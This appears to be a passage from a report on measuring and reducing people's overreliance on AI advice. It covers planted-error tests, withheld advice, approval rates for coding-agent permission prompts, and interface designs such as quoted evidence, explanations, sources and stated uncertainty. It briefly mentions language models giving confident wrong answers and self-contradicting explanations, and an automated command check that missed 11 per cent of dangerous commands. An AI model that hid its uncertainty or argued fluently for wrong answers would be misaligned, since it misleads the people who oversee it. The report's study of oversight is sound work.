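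*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest analysis here, covering almost 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system projected a threat image onto 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners.

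Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real items. A one standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half. But screeners caught only 79 per cent of the real items, while their average for projected threats rose past 90 per cent during the study. The airport chose the items and hiding places for the covert tests, so the detection rate for real smugglers may differ from 79 per cent. The projection score is therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

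Critics have several objections to the method. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic, which can make them too easy to spot. Screeners also see the same images repeatedly, so a rising score may reflect memory as well as skill. A screener who reported every bag would get a perfect score, and the airport's data contained no usable false alarm rate to check for this, because screeners also reject ordinary bags for reasons such as oversized liquids.

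High scores also make it harder to tell screeners apart. At the start of the study, a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, required about 93 projections per screener. By the last half-year, it required 189. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which required 324 projections in that last half-year.

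Projected threats can also show how detection changes within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which detection fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster.

Planting threats also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters. Adding trials that all contained a T helped students find more of the real Ts, but no more of the Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often.

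This is a simple laboratory task, but the same thing could happen with AI advice. If every planted error is a wrong dose, reviewers may get better at spotting wrong doses but not at noticing missing warnings. The monthly catch rate would then overstate how well they catch other errors. An organisation can reduce this problem by planting many kinds of error, including a few that it uses only occasionally.

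### Stopping a planted error from taking effect

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis planted in the AI's advice could give a real patient the wrong treatment, so the system has to hold the decision before anyone can act on it. Adding a false gun to an X-ray image doesn't carry this risk, because no real gun gets through if the screener misses it.

The system stores the model's real advice and shows the version with the planted error only on the reviewer's screen. When the reviewer submits a decision, the system records it as a test result and blocks it from reaching the patient's file, the pharmacy or any other program. It then points out the error, shows the real advice and asks for a new decision. If any step fails, the case should stay open rather than count as approved. Urgent cases should never contain planted errors, because even a short delay could do harm.

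Airports follow a similar procedure. When a screener reports a projected threat, the system reveals that it was fake, and the screener has to examine the bag again without the fake image. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they know that it contains no projected threat. A doctor who has just learned that one answer was planted could likewise assume that the real advice is right.

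To avoid this, the organisation can send the real case to a second reviewer and wait until later to tell the first. The delay also keeps immediate feedback from changing how the first reviewer works, but the second review takes another person's time. A third approach is to plant complete past cases under invented names, so no patient is waiting. The system must still block any order for the invented patient, and the cases must look current.

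### Withheld advice, second readings and later outcomes

Planted errors show how people respond to errors the organisation already knows about. The organisation can learn how advice changes decisions on ordinary cases by delaying the advice in a small random sample of them. The reviewer first decides alone, then sees the advice before the decision takes effect, so nobody loses the benefit of it.

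Suppose the system withholds advice on 200 of 10,000 cases a month. Reviewers disagree with the hidden advice in 24 of the 200, or 12 per cent, but override only 2 per cent of the advice they see from the start. Seeing the advice first lowers disagreement by about ten percentage points, give or take four or five. This alone doesn't show overreliance. If the AI turns out to be right in 22 of the 24 disagreements, the reviewers usually do well to defer. Repeating the sample over several months also shows whether reviewers are losing the ability to do the work alone.

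A blind second reading is meant to find AI errors that the first reviewer accepted. Another person judges a random sample of cases where the first reviewer accepted the AI's advice, without seeing that advice or the first decision. Someone with better evidence must settle any disagreement, because when a strong model and a second reader disagree, the reader is usually wrong. Two people with the same training may also miss the same error. Experiments have given mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets, and Becker and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive. If a model errs in 1 per cent of cases and the first reviewer catches half of its errors, 1,000 second readings will cover only about five accepted errors.

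Some right answers become known later in the normal course of work, such as when a biopsy result comes back or a customer wins an appeal. These answers are often the best evidence available, but they may take months and exist for only some decisions. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan.

Outcomes also need sorting by whether the AI was right, because a monthly average can look excellent while hiding rare but severe failures. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged how worried to be about intensive-care patients. They did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when its predictions were most misleading.

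### Approving an agent's actions and code

Many AI agents ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Each approval is a decision to accept advice, so the acceptance rate has the same weaknesses here.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. The approval rate may have risen because the agent became more reliable or because its users became less careful, and the two figures aren't enough to tell which.

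Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than individual commands. This is plausible, but people also reject sound plans because they would prefer another approach, and they have much less reason to do that with a simple command, such as one that lists the files in a folder.

The 97 per cent approval rate also covers only actions that still produce a prompt. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. Some of the riskiest actions may therefore be missing from the approval rate.

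Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. The technology news site The Decoder, citing Anthropic's data, reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people who have used it for around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5 to 9 per cent of the agent's steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can be good supervision if users notice problems in time, but interrupting the agent after it has deleted a database doesn't restore the data.

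Anthropic's best evidence about approval comes from a test with a planted error. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

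Approving the command was overreliance because the danger was visible in the prompt itself. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, which also suggests that most were recognisably dangerous. Ordinary users may catch dangerous commands at a different rate from the testers because they have their own files to lose. The comparison between early and late prompts is less certain, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and people who reach 50 prompts may work differently from those who don't. Anthropic published the study to support replacing most prompts with its automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The software developer Simon Willison still agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but he points out that the automated check missed 11 per cent of the commands.

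For AI-written code, a high acceptance rate may mostly reflect how helpful the tool feels. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Ziegler and colleagues that the share of suggestions developers accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than other measures were. Feeling productive is a poor guide to results. AI Frontiers describes a 2025 study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which developers with AI tools took 19 per cent longer but believed they had finished 20 per cent faster. Neither finding shows whether the accepted code was correct.

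Later outcomes are more useful for code, because teams can count the AI-written changes they had to reverse or repair. But a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, so a low count doesn't prove that reviewers are catching flaws. Teams can test whether they are by planting known flaws in proposed changes that the system won't let anyone merge.

### Incident reports

Public incident reports show what kinds of failure happen, but they are poor evidence of how common overreliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 incidents, and 147 (11 per cent) counted as overreliance. The models were given only each incident's title and description, which seldom show what the person could have known. They were also told to count users who "did not question or verify" an answer that turned out to be wrong, so some of the 147 may be cases where the user accepted an error that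 nobody could have caught.

One of the researchers labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' votes, and agreed with the models on 78. The models and the researcher each flagged 37 incidents as overreliance, but only 26 of these were the same. The researcher's other 11 were among the 63 that the models had not flagged. If those proportions held for the whole database, about 100 of the models' 147 labels would be right and the models would have missed roughly 200 other cases, so the true total would be about twice the models' count. This estimate is rough, partly because the paper describes the sample as 50 flagged and 50 unflagged incidents, but its results show 37 flagged.

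Ibrahim and colleagues use the labels only to describe broad trends and say that stronger claims would need more checking. Even perfect labels wouldn't give a rate of overreliance, because the database doesn't record how often people used AI without incident. A rise in reports could come from more use of AI, more press attention or less careful users. An organisation's own incident log has the same gaps, and a month with no logged incidents may only mean nobody noticed the errors.

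### A monthly monitoring table

Suppose the hospitals in the pharmacy example have adopted the new screen and now monitor it. Each month, pharmacists see the AI's approval on 40,000 real prescriptions, of which 400 are dangerous. The hospitals also plant 250 dangerous prescriptions from past records under invented names, and the system prevents anyone from dispensing them. It shows the AI's approval on 200 of these and hides it on the other 50. It also hides the approval on 2,000 ordinary prescriptions, so that a missing approval doesn't reveal that a prescription is planted.

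| Month | Acceptance rate, real prescriptions | Median seconds per prescription | Real dangerous prescriptions blocked | Planted errors caught, approval shown | Planted errors caught, approval hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 97.4% | 31 | 232 | 116 of 200 (58%) | 33 of 50 |
| February | 97.5% | 30 | 224 | 112 of 200 (56%) | 31 of 50 |
| March | 97.5% | 30 | 208 | 104 of 200 (52%) | 34 of 50 |
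| April | 97.5% | 28 | 196 | 98 of 200 (49%) | 32 of 50 |
| May | 97.6% | 28 | 172 | 86 of 200 (43%) | 33 of 50 |
| June | 97.6% | 27 | 156 | 78 of 200 (39%) | 32 of 50 |

The acceptance rate hardly changed between January and June, although the number of dangerous prescriptions that pharmacists approved rose from 168 to 244. Only 1 per cent of prescriptions are dangerous. Pharmacists also block about 2 per cent of the safe ones every month, so even if they stopped catching dangerous prescriptions altogether, the acceptance rate would rise only to 98 per cent.

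The hospitals wouldn't know that 400 prescriptions were dangerous each month. They could investigate every block and see that fewer dangerous prescriptions were being stopped, but that might be because the AI was making fewer errors. Pharmacists might also have become quicker with practice. The number of planted errors stays the same while pharmacists catch fewer of them, so a better AI can't be the whole explanation.

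The last column helps to explain the fall. When pharmacists can't see the AI's approval, they catch about 65 per cent of planted errors, the same in June as in January. So their skill has not declined, and the planted errors have not become harder. The pharmacists have changed how they treat prescriptions that the AI has approved.

The hospitals should not react to every monthly change. The drop from 58 to 52 per cent between January and March, for example, could easily be chance. With the approval shown, pharmacists caught 332 of 600 planted errors in the first three months and 262 of 600 in the next three. This is a fall of about 12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 6 to 17, or somewhat wider after allowing for differences between pharmacists).

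The table can't show which pharmacists are responsible. If 60 pharmacists share the work, each sees only three or four planted errors a month with the approval shown. Each would need about two and a half years to see the 100 or so that Buser and colleagues found necessary for even a rough comparison between screeners.

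## Choosing what to show the person, and when

The pharmacists in the monitoring example caught fewer of the AI's errors each month, although they could still spot dangerous prescriptions when the screen hid the AI's approval. An organisation that finds this will often try changing the screen first, because that is cheaper than hiring or retraining people. It could hide the AI's answer until the person has decided, add an explanation, link to sources or show the AI's confidence level.

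Any of these can change how often people are right when the AI is right, and also how often they are right when it is wrong. If the AI errs in a share p of cases, the overall effect is

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × change when the AI is right + p × change when the AI is wrong

Many remedies for overreliance make people more accurate when the AI is wrong but less accurate when it is right. As with the break-even condition, the net effect depends on how often the AI errs. A display can therefore raise accuracy in an experiment where the AI errs in a quarter or half of cases, yet lower it at work if the AI errs less often there.

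### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, tested how much of an AI fact-checker's work people should see. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

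The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time. The researchers compared ten conditions on these 280 sentences, each with its own group of about 72 online raters. One condition gave raters no help, and the other nine showed them different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the share of right answers in five of the conditions.

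| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated from the rest of the row) |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

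Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score didn't prevent the harm. When the overall verdict was wrong, showing it with only a confidence score also made raters do worse. Showing the wrong verdict by itself had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

Quoted evidence was the only display that helped raters when the AI was right without doing clear harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found useful passages even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who saw only the passages had to draw their own conclusion.

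The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is well established in this experiment, but the benefit of evidence alone is less certain. Its overall advantage over no help had a p-value of 0.023, which is weak support when nine displays were each compared with the same baseline. Evidence alone was clearly better than only two of the other eight displays. The finding of no harm also doesn't rule out a real loss of a few points.

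The researchers then combined the two. The AI decided the sentences it was surer of, and a majority vote of evidence-assisted raters decided the other 280. Overall accuracy was 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when unaided raters judged those 280 sentences. Both figures are higher than the AI's accuracy alone, so this is a case of complementarity. But the evidence may not explain the two-point difference. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, whereas the assisted round was open to everyone who had taken part before, which meant many of its raters had more practice.

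Results from a later round support this doubt. By then, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure had risen from 67.3 to 74.1 per cent. Showing raters quoted evidence no longer clearly helped, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 per cent. Combining the AI with practised raters gave an accuracy of 90.3 per cent without evidence and 90.5 per cent with it.

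Paying raters for accuracy didn't fix the problem either. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 per cent right. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, unaided raters scored 67.1 per cent with the bonus and 61.4 without it. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than those who worked unaided. All the displays also slowed people down. Showing only search results took the most time and added almost nothing to accuracy.

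For a much stronger AI, the ranking of the displays would probably change. At the rates in the table, raters score higher with the reasoning and verdicts than with evidence alone if the AI is right more than about 74 per cent of the time. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, they would score about 84 per cent with the reasoning and verdicts and 79 per cent with evidence alone, while raters who always copied the AI would score 95 per cent. These rates come from unusually hard sentences, so the exact figures wouldn't apply elsewhere. But Jain and colleagues also found that raters did better with some fuller displays than with evidence alone where the AI was more confident.

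Showing the evidence alone could still be better if accepting an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer. At the same rates and 95 per cent accuracy, accepting an error would have to be about seven times as bad.

### Asking for a judgement first, and other enforced pauses

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs in medicine are older examples. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

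Two groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also saw a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure. Three other groups each faced a different obstacle, which was answering first, waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicking a button to see it. The researchers found no clear differences among the three obstacles, so the table combines them. The row for right suggestions is estimated from the other two rows.

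| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The obstacles cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent. On those questions, people who faced the obstacles still did far worse than people without AI, and they seem to have lost about five points when the AI was right. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Someone who always copied the AI would have chosen the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, so by that standard rejecting good advice was the larger problem.

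Later work has been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who had also benefited less in the meal experiment. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing functions can worsen automation bias, and warns of alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

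The kind of question also affects overreliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work feel harder. A "what if" question about changing a key step was less effective, and asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone. Yet users thought the "what if" question was more helpful. In the meal experiment, people likewise gave lower ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. An organisation therefore shouldn't choose a forcing function by asking users which one they like.

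When errors are rare, pausing before every decision adds a lot of waiting for each extra error corrected. Suppose a 30-second pause raises the share of errors people correct by 19 percentage points, as the obstacles did on average in the meal experiment. If the AI errs in 1 per cent of cases, people wait a total of about 4.4 hours for each extra error corrected. That may be reasonable before surgery, but not for sorting invoices.

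### Whether explanations cure overreliance

Designers have often added explanations, hoping that people who can see an AI's reasoning will notice when it is faulty. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing explanations with a simple confidence score. About 100 people in each condition judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed.

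On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and the AI scored 84. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88. Adding an explanation to the confidence score did not clearly improve accuracy on any of the tasks, even when a member of the research team wrote it. Explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more often. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

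Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found an exception. Participants looked for the exit from a maze with a simulated AI that suggested the wrong exit a fifth of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's suggested route highlighted, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but it is easy to check whether a coloured line hits a wall. When the researchers instead wrote out the route as a series of moves such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighting. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation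 reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

A later finding in *AI Watchdog* fits this account. Showing people part of an AI's solution made them less likely to accept wrong answers than showing no explanation did. Showing the complete solution, which gave them more steps to check, worked better still.

Explanations therefore don't reliably prevent overreliance. They do when they contain an error that is easy to spot, such as a dose calculation that uses the wrong weight. Every wrong explanation in the maze experiment contained such an error, but a strong model can often give a fluent, consistent argument for a wrong answer. Checking that argument may take as long as redoing the work.

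Even a higher score doesn't prove that an explanation helped people find errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the explanation may only have made people copy a more accurate AI more often.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources give people something to check besides the model's own argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 Americans each answered eight difficult yes/no questions with a language model's help. The model was wrong on four of them. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The last column of the table applies the results to a model that is right 95 per cent of the time.

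| Display | Right answers when the AI was right | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Expected accuracy with a 95% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 75% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 77% |

Showing people sources without an explanation protected them best from wrong answers. Showing sources with an explanation gave the best results when the AI was right, and would also give the best results overall unless the AI was wrong in more than about 43 per cent of cases. The researchers warn that showing sources alone can lower accuracy when the model is much better than its users.

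Sources also improved discrimination, raising d′ from about −0.3 to 0.15 when there was no explanation. The first figure is negative because the researchers chose questions where the wrong answer seemed more plausible than the right one. Even with sources, people could barely tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so this doesn't show how much clicking would help everyone else. A designer could remove the need to click by quoting the relevant passage on the screen, as in the DeepMind experiment.

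The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Several participants wrote that merely seeing sources made an answer more believable, so invented or irrelevant sources could make overreliance worse.

Some of the model's explanations also contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with 70 per cent of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and with 83 per cent when it was consistent. The two groups came from different questions, which may account for some of the gap. Accepting the contradictory answers was overreliance by any definition, because the evidence against them was in the explanations.

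The researchers suggest that software could highlight contradictions. This seems worth trying, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. None of the explanations for right answers did, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting would also make people reject good advice.

### Stating uncertainty

A model can warn its user when it is unsure, but a warning is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models of the time seldom expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47 per cent of their confident answers were wrong. Newer models may be better at this. The paper also found that people relied heavily on answers whether or not the model had marked them as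 certain, and that the human preference ratings used to train models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

The wording of AI advice can make people pay more attention to its uncertainty. In an experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) found that expressions of uncertainty, particularly in the first person, reduced overreliance and made people's answers to medical questions more accurate.

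More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared two displays of a model's uncertainty. One marked how unsure the model was about each token (a word or part of a word), and the other marked uncertainty for each relation the answer described. People who saw the token display agreed with the AI more and were more confident in their own answers.

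Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions and flags 25 of those answers as doubtful, along with 95 of its right answers. About one in five doubtful answers is then wrong, compared with about one in 35 of the others. A person could find half of the errors by checking only the 120 doubtful answers, but rejecting them all without checking would discard 95 right answers along with the 25 wrong ones. The display therefore needs an instruction to check doubtful answers and an easy way to do so.

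Stating uncertainty on some answers can also make people rely too much on the others. In this example, the answers without a warning still contain the other 25 errors, and a reader who has learned to look for warnings may stop looking for anything else.

### Showing opposed arguments

Another way to stop people from accepting one persuasive answer is to have the AI argue for two opposing answers. When Jain and colleagues showed raters one full output calling a sentence accurate and another calling it inaccurate, the harm from wrong verdicts disappeared, but so did the benefit of right ones. Raters may have ignored both arguments, which were twice as long as any other display. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so a shorter debate between better-trained models might do more.

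Bansal and colleagues tried giving the second argument only when it seemed most useful. Their AI explained its top answer when it was confident and argued for its two most likely answers when it wasn't. This made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but didn't clearly improve accuracy. People still had to find the AI's high-confidence errors without seeing a counter-argument. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, most of the improvement came on questions the model had got right.

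According to Jain and colleagues, earlier research found that debate helps a judge when the AI has information the judge lacks, and does little otherwise. Debate might therefore suit a much stronger model, which will usually have information its user lacks. But if the model is right 95 times in 100, the opposing argument defends a wrong answer in those 95 cases, and a strong model may defend it well. Users would need to recognise the better argument nearly every time to avoid losing more right answers than they gained.

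### Adapting help to the user's trust

The same display may help a person who distrusts the AI and harm one who trusts it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore changed the display according to how much people said they trusted the AI. For each of 30 decisions, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned who was right, and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. People with a degree answered school science questions in one version of the study, and doctors diagnosed written cases in another.

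Trust in the AI was a good predictor of the kind of mistake people would make next. Doctors with high trust accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent for doctors with lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent for doctors with higher trust.

When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When it was above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong. The researchers measured inappropriate reliance in cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed, adding the share of wrong advice that people accepted to the share of right advice that they rejected. Supporting explanations reduced this total by 9 to 38 per cent when trust was low, and counter-arguments by 19 to 36 per cent when trust was high. Showing either kind of explanation all the time worked less well,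 and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced inappropriate reliance. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not help.

The effects of the explanations are less certain than they look from the percentages, partly because each group had only 20 or 30 people. When a supporting explanation appeared, people had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so part of the benefit may have come from the delay. The comparisons also cover only moments when trust was low or high, and the explanations could have affected whose trust stayed low or high.

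A larger problem is that high trust in a strong model may be justified. The simulated AI was right 64 to 71 per cent of the time, while people alone scored 67 per cent on the science questions and 74 per cent on the diagnoses. If an AI is nearly always right, most users should have high trust in it, so most would often see arguments against right answers.

In a small test with a real language model, the changes reduced high-trust people's acceptance of wrong advice from 56 to 42 per cent. The invented reviewer disagrees with the AI on 260 cases, and the AI is wrong on 30 of them. The same drop would prevent about four of those 30 possible errors. But the reviewer would lose about as many right answers if acceptance of right advice on the other 230 cases fell by about two percentage points.

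An organisation would also need to know how much each user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier decisions, and none reliably detected when trust was low or high. Asking people after every case would avoid this problem but would take time. In many jobs, people don't learn whether the AI was right, so their trust may have little to do with its accuracy.

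### Which display to try first

The last column of the table shows when each change would raise accuracy, estimated with the formula at the start of this section. The estimates assume that people would respond as they did in the experiments, but a different error rate might change their behaviour.

| Change | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | AI error rate at which the change raises accuracy |
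|---|---|---|---|
| Show quoted evidence instead of no help | +8 points | No clear change | Any, but practised raters gained nothing |
| Show evidence alone instead of evidence, reasoning and verdicts | −7 points | +19 points | Above about 26% |
| Put an obstacle before the suggestion | About −5 points | +19 points | Above about 21% |
| Add an explanation to a bare answer | +11 points | −5 points | Below about 70% |
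| Add sources to a bare answer | +6 points, possibly chance | +10 points | Any |
| Remove the explanation but keep the sources | −7 points | +9 points | Above about 43% |
| Express doubt in the first person | Depends on how often right answers carry a warning | People accept fewer errors | Depends on how well the doubt tracks errors |
| Show opposed arguments | No clear change | No clear change | No evidence of a gain |

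For a model that is usually right, the best display to try first is its answer with a short explanation and the decisive evidence quoted beside it. The explanation helps people accept right answers, and the quotation lets them check the answer without opening another page. The display should quote the original evidence rather than the model's summary, which can repeat the model's mistake. The pharmacy's new screen follows the same principle by showing kidney results next to the AI's approval.

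If the person is there to catch rare and dangerous errors, the organisation should also test a version that shows the evidence first and the AI's answer only after the person has decided. This will probably take longer and produce fewer right answers, so it makes sense where accepting a wrong answer is many times worse than rejecting a right one. Where the AI's confidence is low and people do at least as well as it does, showing quoted evidence without the AI's answer is the better starting point.

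The organisation should compare the new display with the current one in a controlled test. It should repeat the test once people have had several weeks of practice, because the DeepMind raters stopped benefiting from the display that had helped them most.

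## Choosing which cases the person decides, and whether to keep the review

However the AI's advice is displayed, a person who sees it on every case can still accept wrong answers and override right ones. An organisation can avoid some of these errors by letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to people, or by having people judge without seeing the AI's advice. If human review does more harm than good, the organisation can also drop it where the law allows.

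### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) use a single curve, V(x), to work out which cases to automate. For each case, the AI gives a probability x, such as the probability that a statement is true. This probability has to be calibrated, meaning that 70 per cent of the statements with an x of 0.7 are true. V(x) is the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing x.

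An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability

max(x, 1 − x)

The organisation should automate the cases where always copying the AI's likelier answer would score higher than V(x), and give people the cases where V(x) is higher. Where V(x) is lower, people rely too little on the AI, because they would do better to copy that answer every time.

To estimate the curve, the researchers had 1,501 American adults each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and a chance to win $20.

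| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone right | People shown that probability right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33 and 69 per cent, and worse when it was more confident than that. These differences almost cancelled out, so people scored 73.5 per cent overall and the AI alone would have scored 73.3.

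Replacing the AI's exact probability with a vaguer figure on the cases people decide does not make them more accurate, though hiding the probability might make them work harder. Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was at 50 per cent. But the curve of people's accuracy against the AI's probability bends upwards, so their accuracy at 50 per cent is no higher than the average of their accuracy at 40 and 60 per cent.

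The researchers then tested five policies on 2,000 new people. The AI alone would again have scored 73.3 per cent.

| Policy | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
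| People decide every case with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case with one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so it achieved complementarity. Almost all of that gain came from dividing up the cases. Showing people the AI's probability on their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

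The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This was not quite true. People without the AI did slightly better than expected, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also easier for people. But the error was small, and the method ranked the main choices correctly.

### Why people underused confident advice

The fact-checkers relied too little on the AI mainly because they were too sure of themselves. Statements they reported as definitely false were true 29 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their tendency to give the AI too little weight would have raised it by only 0.1.

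Radiologists made the opposite mistake in an experiment that Alex Moehring discussed in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. More than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI. They assessed their own evidence roughly correctly but gave the AI too little weight. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, but seeing its assessment did not improve their average accuracy.

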